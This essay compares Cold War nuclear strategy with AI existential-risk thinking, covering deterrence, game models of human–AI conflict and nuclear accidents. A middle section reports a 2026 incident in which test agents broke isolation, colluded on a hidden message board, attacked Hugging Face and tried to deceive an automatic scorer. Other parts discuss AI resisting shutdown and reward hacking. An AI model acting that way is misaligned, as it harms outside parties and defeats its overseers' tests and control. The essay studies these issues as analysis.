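# Where the Comparison Between AI Existential Risk and Cold War Nuclear Strategy Fails

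## Who were the nuclear strategists, and why are AI risk thinkers compared with them?

The defense intellectuals were the civilian analysts who developed American nuclear strategy from the late 1940s on, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. They asked how the United States could deter a Soviet attack, how a nuclear war might still begin, and how it might end. A newer, separate group of researchers studies AI existential risk, which is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. Writers on AI often compare the two groups because both are specialists who reason about an unprecedented catastrophe. Some make the comparison to give the AI researchers credibility, and others to warn them. Whether a particular difference between nuclear weapons and software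 matters depends on the conclusion the writer wants to draw.

### RAND and its strategists

In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Carol Cohn (1987) described defense intellectuals as civilians, virtually all of them men, who moved in and out of government, working sometimes as officials or consultants and sometimes at universities and think tanks.

Much of this traffic ran through RAND. The US Army Air Forces set up Project RAND in 1946, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep the civilian talent that had helped win the Second World War. The mathematicians and engineers they gathered were to develop a science of war, according to RAND's *Our History*. In 1948 RAND left Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. The Ford Foundation made this possible with an interest-free loan and a guarantee for a bank loan, $1 million in all, according to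 Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. The Air Force still paid for much of RAND's work, which limited its independence. A 1965 memorandum by the strategist Bernard Brodie, *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, carried an Air Force contract number on its opening page, next to a notice that its views were not official policy.

Brodie took up the subject before almost anyone else. In August 1945 he was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale. Within days of the news from Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped working on sea power and began *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited and partly wrote. In it he argued that the chief purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars, but from now on it had to be to avert them. They would do this through deterrence, which means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose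 more than it gains. Deterrence works only if the opponent has something to lose, knows about the threat and believes it.

Albert Wohlstetter, who worked on the basing of American bombers at RAND, doubted that the United States could count on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that Western defence policy had almost returned to its assumptions from before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The economist Thomas Schelling treated conflict as a form of bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and later argued that armed force can hurt as well as conquer, so the threat of hurt is itself an asset. These strategists read one another's drafts. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thanked more than thirty members of the RAND staff, including Brodie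 and Schelling, for criticism and advice.

Herman Kahn brought the subject to the public. He joined RAND in 1947, and his twelve hours of lectures at Princeton in 1959 became *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). John Wohlstetter (2010) writes in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from Kahn's work, that the book sold 30,000 copies. By the time of *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), Kahn had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* notes that he became one of the models for the film character Dr. Strangelove.

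Besides weapons studies, the group produced conceptual analysis, such as Kahn's work on deterrence. He distinguished three things that a country might want to deter: a direct attack on itself, an extreme provocation short of that, and smaller provocations that call for a measured reply. He then argued that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. To show that these qualities can conflict, he imagined a Doomsday Machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. Such a machine would be as frightening as possible, but it would not be controllable, because nobody could call it off.

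The strategists relied so heavily on imaginary machines because the war they studied had never taken place. The only nuclear attacks in history came from a country with a monopoly on the bomb, against an enemy close to defeat. Those attacks provided almost no evidence about an exchange between two nuclear powers, or about thermonuclear weapons a thousand times as strong. Kahn joked about the shortage of people with "relevant practical experience in the conduct of thermonuclear wars", a remark quoted in a Christianity Today review. Generals had no more of that experience than mathematicians did, which helps explain how civilians in their thirties came to advise the Air Force. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* gives the same reason for the rise of theory over experience.

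The analysts used game theory (the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose), war games, and systems analysis, which compares whole weapons programmes by cost and effect. Kahn knew the objection to putting numbers on guesses. He replied that analysis without numbers misleads people just as easily, that even a hunch is hard to communicate accurately without a quantity, and that he had used "could" and "might" throughout his text for this reason. He also conceded that nobody could calculate the extreme outcomes of an attack.

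The journalist Fred Kaplan was less forgiving of the civilian strategists, who he thought relied too heavily on quantitative analysis for which they had hardly any data, according to Li's (2016) student thesis on the RAND strategist William Kaufmann. Li defends Kaufmann as more realistic than some of his colleagues but does not dispute the shortage of data. Historians at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science say this style of reasoning began to decline in the mid-1970s, after détente had eased the fear of war and defeat in Vietnam had discredited the advisers who promised that rational method would bring victory.

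Kahn feared a cataclysm before the year 2000, and perhaps by 1965, unless people thought more clearly about nuclear weapons. No cataclysm came, but that could equally be because the strategists helped, because they exaggerated the danger, or because everyone was lucky.

### What AI existential risk means

Researchers who worry about AI start from how developers build AI systems, because they have no event like Hiroshima to start from. Developers train a large AI model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on the tasks and ratings that the developers chose. If the model acquires some other aim that happens to earn high scores in training, the procedure will not correct it. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

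Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance. The argument for catastrophe concerns more capable systems, and in its strongest version superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, computers and influence, and harder to achieve after being switched off. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore have reason to gather resources, resist correction, and behave well until people could no longer stop it. Humans could lose control of their future, or die out, as a side effect of its pursuit of an aim that had nothing to do with them.

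A comparison with horses illustrates the last step. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes it from another historian, Matthew Lowenstein. Horses multiplied for as long as people needed their labour. Britain had about 3.3 million of them in 1911, and by 1965 only 21,000 still worked on British farms. Engines had replaced them, though nobody hated them, and those that remain live on human goodwill. Lowenstein argues that people might come to live on the goodwill of a superintelligence, and that nobody knows how to build one that would reliably have any. The comparison is incomplete because people still decide what AI to build and where to use it, whereas horses had no say in building the engine.

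The earlier steps are also open to dispute: whether superintelligence is coming, whether very capable systems will have lasting aims of their own, and whether their makers would notice the trouble in time. Catastrophe could also happen without misalignment, for example if a criminal or a government used an obedient AI to design a biological weapon. In such cases the danger is a person with a powerful tool, which is much closer to what the nuclear strategists had in mind.

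### Three people and groups who draw the comparison

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) draws the comparison most directly, and as a warning. It compares the working life of people concerned with AI risk to passages from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later became famous as a whistleblower. Ellsberg remembered working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, with the lights on all night and lunches where nobody talked about anything but work. When he offered an opinion at his first meeting, Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg was delighted because he felt he had found a home. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, never joined RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to draw on it.

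Belfield had heard AI risk researchers say the same about their own pensions, and also recognized the sense of secret insight, the high salaries and the scarcity of women. The likeness is uncomfortable because Ellsberg's colleagues were working flat out to counter a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The evidence for it is thin, since it consists of Ellsberg's recollections and Belfield's impressions of a community he knows. Belfield conceded this to a critic, and said he wanted to give readers a memorable cautionary example rather than measure how often such mistakes happen.

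Ferguson argues that the world now needs someone of Henry Kissinger's range to write the AI equivalent of *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. Kissinger, then an academic, published that book in 1957, and argued in it that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was too dangerous for anyone to believe. Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His example of a similar monopoly today is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

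Ferguson's remedies come from the later Cold War. He proposes détente between Washington and Beijing, an arms control agreement that extends to AI, and a regime like the nuclear non-proliferation regime of the late 1960s to stop models as powerful as Mythos from spreading. He also proposes a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He ends by warning that humanity is in danger from an "alien intelligence" of its own making, but he calls the geopolitical danger the most serious, and nearly all of his proposals address rival states and rival firms.

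The best-known use of the comparison is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which hundreds of scientists and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks on the scale of society "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the gravest risks, and that a short statement might make this easier. The signatories compared dangers rather than groups of people, but Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, brought in the nuclear scientists when he called for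 the conversations they were having before the bomb existed. Those scientists were physicists who could still have declined to build it, whereas the defense intellectuals came afterwards and took the bomb as given.

Even this brief comparison drew criticism. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects that likening AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It argues that nuclear winter is the better model, with effects that cascade slowly and uncertainly through global systems. The objection concerns what kind of catastrophe to expect and does not challenge the signatories' claim that the risk deserves priority.

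### Four conclusions and a test

These writers are after different things. The comparison can support at least four conclusions, and they lean on it to very different degrees.

One claim the comparison is used to support is that thinking hard about an unprecedented catastrophe is respectable work. Kahn had to defend even asking how a thermonuclear war might go, and the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk felt similarly embarrassed to talk about extinction. This argument requires only that both dangers be grave, new and not absurdly improbable, so the technical differences between bombs and neural networks hardly matter. Because it assumes so little, its conclusion is modest, and the answers people give to a respectable question may still be wrong.

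The nuclear precedent gives weaker support than its admirers suppose to the bolder conclusion that formal models can replace missing data. Their argument is that if game theory could guide policy on a war nobody had fought, perhaps it can guide policy on a technology nobody has yet built. Using game theory this way requires the analyst to know who the players are, what they can do and roughly what they want. Kaplan's complaint suggests that the method was shaky even in nuclear strategy.

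Ferguson's proposals also depend on the conclusion that nuclear remedies can be applied to AI, which requires a close and specific likeness between the two cases. A treaty that limits missiles works because each side can count the other's missiles, and a threat of retaliation works because the other side fears it. Anyone who applies such a remedy to AI has to show that the conditions that made it work exist there too.

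Belfield concludes that closed groups of experts can be badly wrong, however clever and well-meaning their members are. Cohn had reached a similar conclusion from inside the strategists' world. She learned their jargon, enjoyed it, and noticed that as she became fluent she stopped thinking about the dead. Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, describes the same change in a later generation in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). Newcomers have to speak the language to get in, and getting in narrows what they see. Larkin admits that she felt impatient with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon. The problem comes from how the experts live, whom they listen to and who can check their work, rather than from the weapons they study, and AI risk thinkers only partly resemble the strategists in these respects. Ellsberg's colleagues worked from classified estimates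 that few people could challenge, whereas Belfield published on an open forum, where readers disputed the essay in the comments.

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons invalidates only those conclusions that depended on the two being alike in that respect. For example, inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, but computer chips give off none. This makes nuclear inspections hard to copy for AI, but it has no bearing on whether a group of like-minded analysts can talk itself into an error.

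### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works to see how scholars use the analogy in practice. Hatz searched two large databases of scholarly literature, a preprint archive and the web for English-language texts that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and followed up the reference lists of the selected works. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or AI governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties or law to particular military uses.

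The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence and arms races;
- international institutions and agreements, where the International Atomic Energy Agency is a frequent model;
- domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power stations on risk thresholds, liability and the reporting of accidents.

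The defense intellectuals' own ideas matter mainly in the work on security and strategy. For example, Stafford and colleagues developed a mathematical model that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, investing in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

Hatz accepts the differences that critics of the analogy list: AI is software, it has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and there is less agreement about its dangers than there was about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy is still useful in many of the ways authors use it, because they are often not proposing to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help them specify how the two cases differ. Some collect warnings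 about what failed. Others point out that serious people in the 1940s proposed handing atomic energy to an international body, to show that equally radical plans for AI can be discussed. Hatz thinks these uses require some similarity between the two cases, but far less than copying a policy would.

The finding describes what authors do, and the way Hatz chose them limits how far it generalizes. A search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find people who think there are lessons to draw. Hatz also doesn't count how many of the 43 depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear weapons.

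The point about warnings is also too generous, because a warning carries over only if the cause of the original failure is present in the new case. Toby Ord, whose work is among the 43, observes that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He infers that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to keep rivals behind while they finish their safety work. His warning holds only if secrets leak from AI laboratories about as readily as they leaked from Los Alamos.

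Hatz's survey also includes evidence against Ferguson's argument. Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up, and argues that China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But a proposal from the side that is ahead can look like an attempt to stay ahead. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy for that reason. They add that the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, Ferguson's remedy has a problem that already existed in the nuclear case and does not depend on any difference between warheads and software.

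## Can a dangerous AI system be deterred as a rival state could be?

Nuclear strategy dealt with governments and weapons, and only the governments made choices. Schelling and Wohlstetter studied how to prevent a war by influencing a few people in Moscow who could weigh what they stood to lose. Weapons could malfunction, and Kahn imagined an automatically triggered Doomsday Machine, but strategists did not have to account for weapons with goals of their own.

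Much of the concern about AI, like nuclear deterrence, involves conflict between states. If two governments use obedient AI systems against each other, whether they could deter each other from building such systems is still a question about states. A misaligned AI is different because it has aims of its own. Developers have no reliable way to give an AI system exactly the aims they intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Nuclear strategy had no counterpart to this problem because missiles have no aims, so the United States never had to deter its own.

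*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) describes two ways training goes wrong. Sometimes the reward measures the wrong thing. Researchers who trained an AI to race a boat in a video game rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. In other cases the reward is right but the AI learns the wrong goal from it. Another team trained an AI to gather apples in a simple game where it could also pick up shields against monsters. It kept collecting shields when it entered a world without monsters.

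These mistakes are harmless in a game. A system with a similar flaw and the abilities of a large organisation could become an opponent its makers built by accident. It would not need to be conscious, since in game theory a preference is only a consistent pattern in an actor's choices.

### What deterrence asks of an opponent

To deter an opponent, a government has to know roughly what the opponent values. American officials were not sure what Soviet leaders valued. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that President Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, described the Soviet Union as driven by a "new fanatic faith" and warned that the Kremlin might be tempted to strike by surprise once it had enough atomic bombs. Some officials concluded that the United States should not wait. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a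 war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if he got the order.

Truman rejected preventive war, and so did NSC-68 itself. The diplomat George Kennan had argued since 1946 that Soviet leaders were cautious and would withdraw when they met strong resistance. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration had similar fears about Mao's China, and considered attacking its nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. Neither country launched the attack that the pessimists expected. Officials have often declared unfamiliar opponents immune to threats, and this history is a reason to be cautious about such claims.

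However, the doubts about Soviet leaders were about degree. Officials disagreed about how many lives those leaders would sacrifice to spread communism, but hardly anyone thought they were indifferent to losing Moscow, their army and their own lives. Americans could also learn more by negotiating with them and by watching what they did in Berlin and Korea. The uncertainty about AI is more basic, because good scores in training do not reveal a system's aims. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, adds that AI systems often behave unpredictably in circumstances unlike their training, and that people have little insight into how they form plans.

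AI developers have advantages that Cold War analysts of the Soviet leadership lacked. They can run the same system thousands of times and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. But a developer who discovered in this way that a system had the wrong aims would have little reason to threaten it, since the obvious response would be to retrain it or shut it down.

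Deterrence also requires that the opponent can lose something it values. American planners could target Soviet cities, factories and armed forces. Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, and that biological and chemical weapons may not affect it. But it depends on computers and electricity, so people can threaten to shut it down. The threat is weaker if the system has copied itself widely. Salib and Goldstein note that copies that share the same goals and can coordinate amount to a single decision-maker, which might readily sacrifice one copy.

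The opponent must then understand the threat and believe it. Understanding should be easy for a capable AI. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long out of date, matched or outdid people on most tests of working out what someone else believes. Getting an AI to believe the threat is harder, because that depends on whether people would really carry it out. Turning off one company's servers would do little economic damage. If a system had spread across the internet, the equivalent might be to shut down the internet everywhere, an option that RAND researcher Michael Vermeer examined in 2025. An AI might reasonably doubt that governments would do so much damage to their own economies, just as Kissinger doubted that anyone would believe a threat to start an all-out nuclear war.

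### Why a threat needs an assurance

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step deters people only if it comes with a promise not to shoot those who stand still. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The promise is usually implicit, so it is easy to forget.

Whether an opponent can be deterred depends partly on what it expects to happen if it does not attack. Suppose that an attack is worth 100 to the opponent if it succeeds and −200 if it fails, and that the chance of success is 0.3. The attack's expected value is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 200 = −110. An opponent that expects peace if it does nothing, which is worth 0, will hold back. But suppose that the opponent is an AI system that expects its owners to shut it down or retrain it even if it does not attack, and that this is as bad for it as a failed attack.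 It does better by attacking, even though it will probably lose, because −110 is better than −200.

With the same numbers, an attack that succeeds with probability *p* has an expected value of 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*), or 300*p* − 200. The opponent does better by attacking only if *p* is high enough for this to exceed the value it expects from restraint.

| What the opponent expects if it holds back | Value of restraint | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
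|---|---|---|
| Profitable dealings with the other side | 40 | 80% |
| Peace and nothing more | 0 | 67% |
| A 45% chance of peace, otherwise shutdown | −110 | 30% |
| Certain shutdown or retraining | −200 | 0% |

An opponent that is certain it will be shut down gains by attacking if it has any chance of success. Stronger defences would make the attack less likely to work, but they would not make restraint the better choice. A harsher punishment could in principle, but at a 30 per cent chance of success, the loss from failure would have to rise from 200 to about 329 before the opponent preferred to wait. It is hard to say what that punishment would be, because little could be worse for a system pursuing an aim than losing all ability to pursue it, unless people deliberately worked against the aim. Salib and Goldstein likewise argue that fines and criminal penalties would not deter AI systems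 that already expected their owners to switch them off.

Promising to leave the AI in peace works better than making a harsher threat. In the example, the AI needs to believe only that it has a better than 45 per cent chance of being left in peace. But its owners would find it hard to offer even that honestly. Salib and Goldstein observe that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80 per cent. Companies routinely retire old software, which is legal, and the case for replacing the system is stronger still if it is also dangerous.

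Once Soviet forces could retaliate, an American surprise attack would have been a disaster for Americans too, so Soviet leaders had some reason to believe that restraint would bring them peace. An AI system that people can safely switch off has no such reason to expect that restraint will protect it.

Developers could instead try to build systems that are indifferent to being shut down. Such a system would lose nothing by showing restraint, and nobody would have to promise it anything. But developers who succeeded would have solved an important part of the alignment problem and would have less need for deterrence.

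### Could AI systems have something to lose?

Salib and Goldstein think the law could supply the missing assurance. They begin with a game in which humans and AI systems can each either attack the other side or leave it alone. If both sides refrain, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates this prisoner's dilemma because it treats AI systems as property that their owners may delete.

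One remedy is to forbid companies to delete or needlessly reprogram AI systems. This can work in the model. If humans exploit the AI's labour but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 from obeying, it does better than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans keep 3,500. But the peace is fragile. If humans attacking an AI that doesn't fight back yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI also has reason to suspect that humans will withdraw a protection that costs them money.

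They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. A treaty in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Small bargains are easier to enforce. For example, an AI might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own purposes. Both parties gain from each bargain, and an AI that attacked would give up all the later ones. In terms of the earlier example, trade raises the value of restraint from −200 to above 0.

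Even then, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace is not guaranteed, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the new game, meaning that neither side can do better by changing course alone. Each side should cooperate if it expects the other to, and attack if it expects an attack. They hope that legal rights and a long record of kept bargains would give each side the confidence to cooperate, so the outcome again depends on Schelling's assurance.

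Goldstein's paper on war is more pessimistic. It uses a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. If two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that. War still happens when the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI. Humans and AI have no past wars to learn from, and scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory. AI abilities may also grow suddenly, which gives humans a reason to act before the balance of power shifts, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An agreement to keep an off-switch does not solve the problem, because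 accepting the switch makes the AI weaker.

The two works are compatible, since one explains why conflict is likely if people do nothing and the other suggests what they could do. An awkward drawback of the proposal is that people would be giving money and legal standing to systems they know to be misaligned. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous to humans, and they argue against giving AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. Enforcing these limits would require much of the monitoring and control that the bargain was supposed to make less necessary.

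Salib and Goldstein also limit their argument to AI of moderate power. People can switch off a weak system, and a system that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to gain from trade or to fear from war. They expect the range in between to be wide, because even an AI that is better than people at everything can gain by buying human labour when its own is more valuable elsewhere. If they are wrong, the period in which a bargain could keep the peace may be short.

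### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how AI systems respond to threats. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and was told that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

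Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

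Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers to the test before they broke in. The agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the answer improperly, so they looked for information that would help them deceive it. OpenAI had initially reported that they broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, around 60 seemed to be mainly seeking ways to deceive the scorer, and around 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the agents and the investigators had little time to check the results.

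The first explanation of the agents' motive was incomplete, even though OpenAI had their written reasoning. This bears on whether people can know what an AI system prefers. Intelligence services trying to understand the Politburo had no comparable record of its reasoning, but they were studying human beings with familiar fears. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives.

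The agents also believed they faced a threat, since they expected the scorer to fail them for cheating. They responded by trying to defeat the scorer, probably because many had nothing to lose. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had these impossible tasks. Such an agent would fail if it obeyed the rules, so the prospect of failing for breaking them gave it no reason to stop. The AI in the example is in the same position, because it expects to be shut down whatever it does.

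Some of the agents' written reasoning is close to this arithmetic. Agents that had seen an improperly obtained answer considered themselves disqualified, and others pressed them to use their remaining effort on risky experiments that would benefit the group. One of them, which had a very large allowance of work left, hesitated and then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A threat against that agent alone would have achieved little, because it thought its own prospects were gone and it valued the others' success.

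The agents also differed from a hostile state in important ways. They were trying to pass a test, made no demands, and showed no sign of seeking territory, power over people or their own survival. They knew that the attack was outside their task, and none of them alerted a human, but they seldom considered deceiving humans, as opposed to automatic checks. A few showed restraint for reasons unrelated to punishment. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the plan. Their restraint apparently came from training, which suggests that training is a more promising way to influence such systems than threats.

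Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra worries about the trend towards larger groups of agents and longer plans, and thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. This is a personal judgement about where the trend leads, and it assumes that the agents' aims will grow along with their abilities, which a week of cheating on a test cannot establish.

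OpenAI also restricted the investigation to certain dates and questions, and could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought this set a bad example for future AI systems, which might learn that a system that gets caught disappears. OpenAI had good reason to withdraw a model that had attacked another company, but the reader has identified the same difficulty with assurance, because each sensible decision to remove a misbehaving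 model makes it harder to promise the next one that it will benefit from giving itself up.

### Is deterrence the wrong frame?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as an adversary. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people remained in charge. They argue that an AI system can do great harm only if people give it the power to, and that companies will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. Businesses already control unreliable machines and employees by auditing them, monitoring them, limiting their permissions and installing fail-safes. On this view, people can control AI systems in similar ways and do not need to deter them.

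The July incident partly supports them. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, told them to practise hacking and failed to isolate them properly, which are ordinary mistakes that a company can correct. No one had to negotiate to end the attack. It faded after a large share of the agents stopped running on July 12, probably because some outside process had ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

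But OpenAI had already tried a correction of this kind. Agents had been using an earlier message board in June, and by July 4 their activity had caused an outage. The company investigated, fixed the weakness it had found and erased the old messages. It approved new experiments on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up another board. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly reply that OpenAI should have had better security. But they assume that companies will be careful before giving AI systems more freedom, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days even though it knew about the problem.

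In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew a distinction in nuclear strategy between deterrence, which discourages an attack, and defence, which limits the damage if one comes. Deterrence depends on what the opponent thinks, but a defence such as a locked door works even if the burglar is irrational. The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are mostly defences, so they do not require anyone to know an AI system's preferences or win its trust.

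American strategists relied on deterrence because they had no way to disarm the Soviet Union without risking an enormous war. People can still disarm an AI system by turning it off, and as long as that remains true, doing so is easier and more dependable than threatening it. They would need deterrence if a system escaped their control and they could no longer be sure they could stop it. By then they would probably have tried to shut it down already, so it would have little reason to believe any promise to leave it alone.

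## Did nuclear danger ever come from the machines themselves?

Nuclear weapons and the computers used to detect an attack both malfunctioned during the Cold War. Some of the era's most dangerous moments involved no hostile decision in Moscow or Washington. Nuclear strategy therefore had to deal with machine failures as well as a human adversary.

### A bomber, a computer test and a satellite

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. Each bomb had a pin that kept it from arming. The crew could pull the pin from the cockpit with a cord, but it was unlikely to come out by accident because it had to be pulled sideways. As the aircraft broke up, its bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin from one bomb. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review from Sandia, a laboratory that engineers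 American nuclear weapons, on what happened next. A generator supplied power as the bomb fell clear, pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

One more switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and kept the bomb from exploding. Sandia's engineers noted in an internal film that switches of this kind had operated by accident in more than thirty other incidents.

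The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the impact turned this bomb's safety switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts the switch needed to work. The bombs were in the air because the Air Force kept armed bombers flying around the clock in case of a Soviet surprise attack. It ended the practice only after another crash, in Greenland in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

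On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software on its warning computers, and a simulated attack somehow passed from the test into the regular display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote four months later that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

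The false data lasted three minutes, and NORAD took eight to become confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left without the president. The warning centre checked with its radar sites, which had detected no missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Relations with Moscow were also fairly calm that week, so officers were sceptical from the start.

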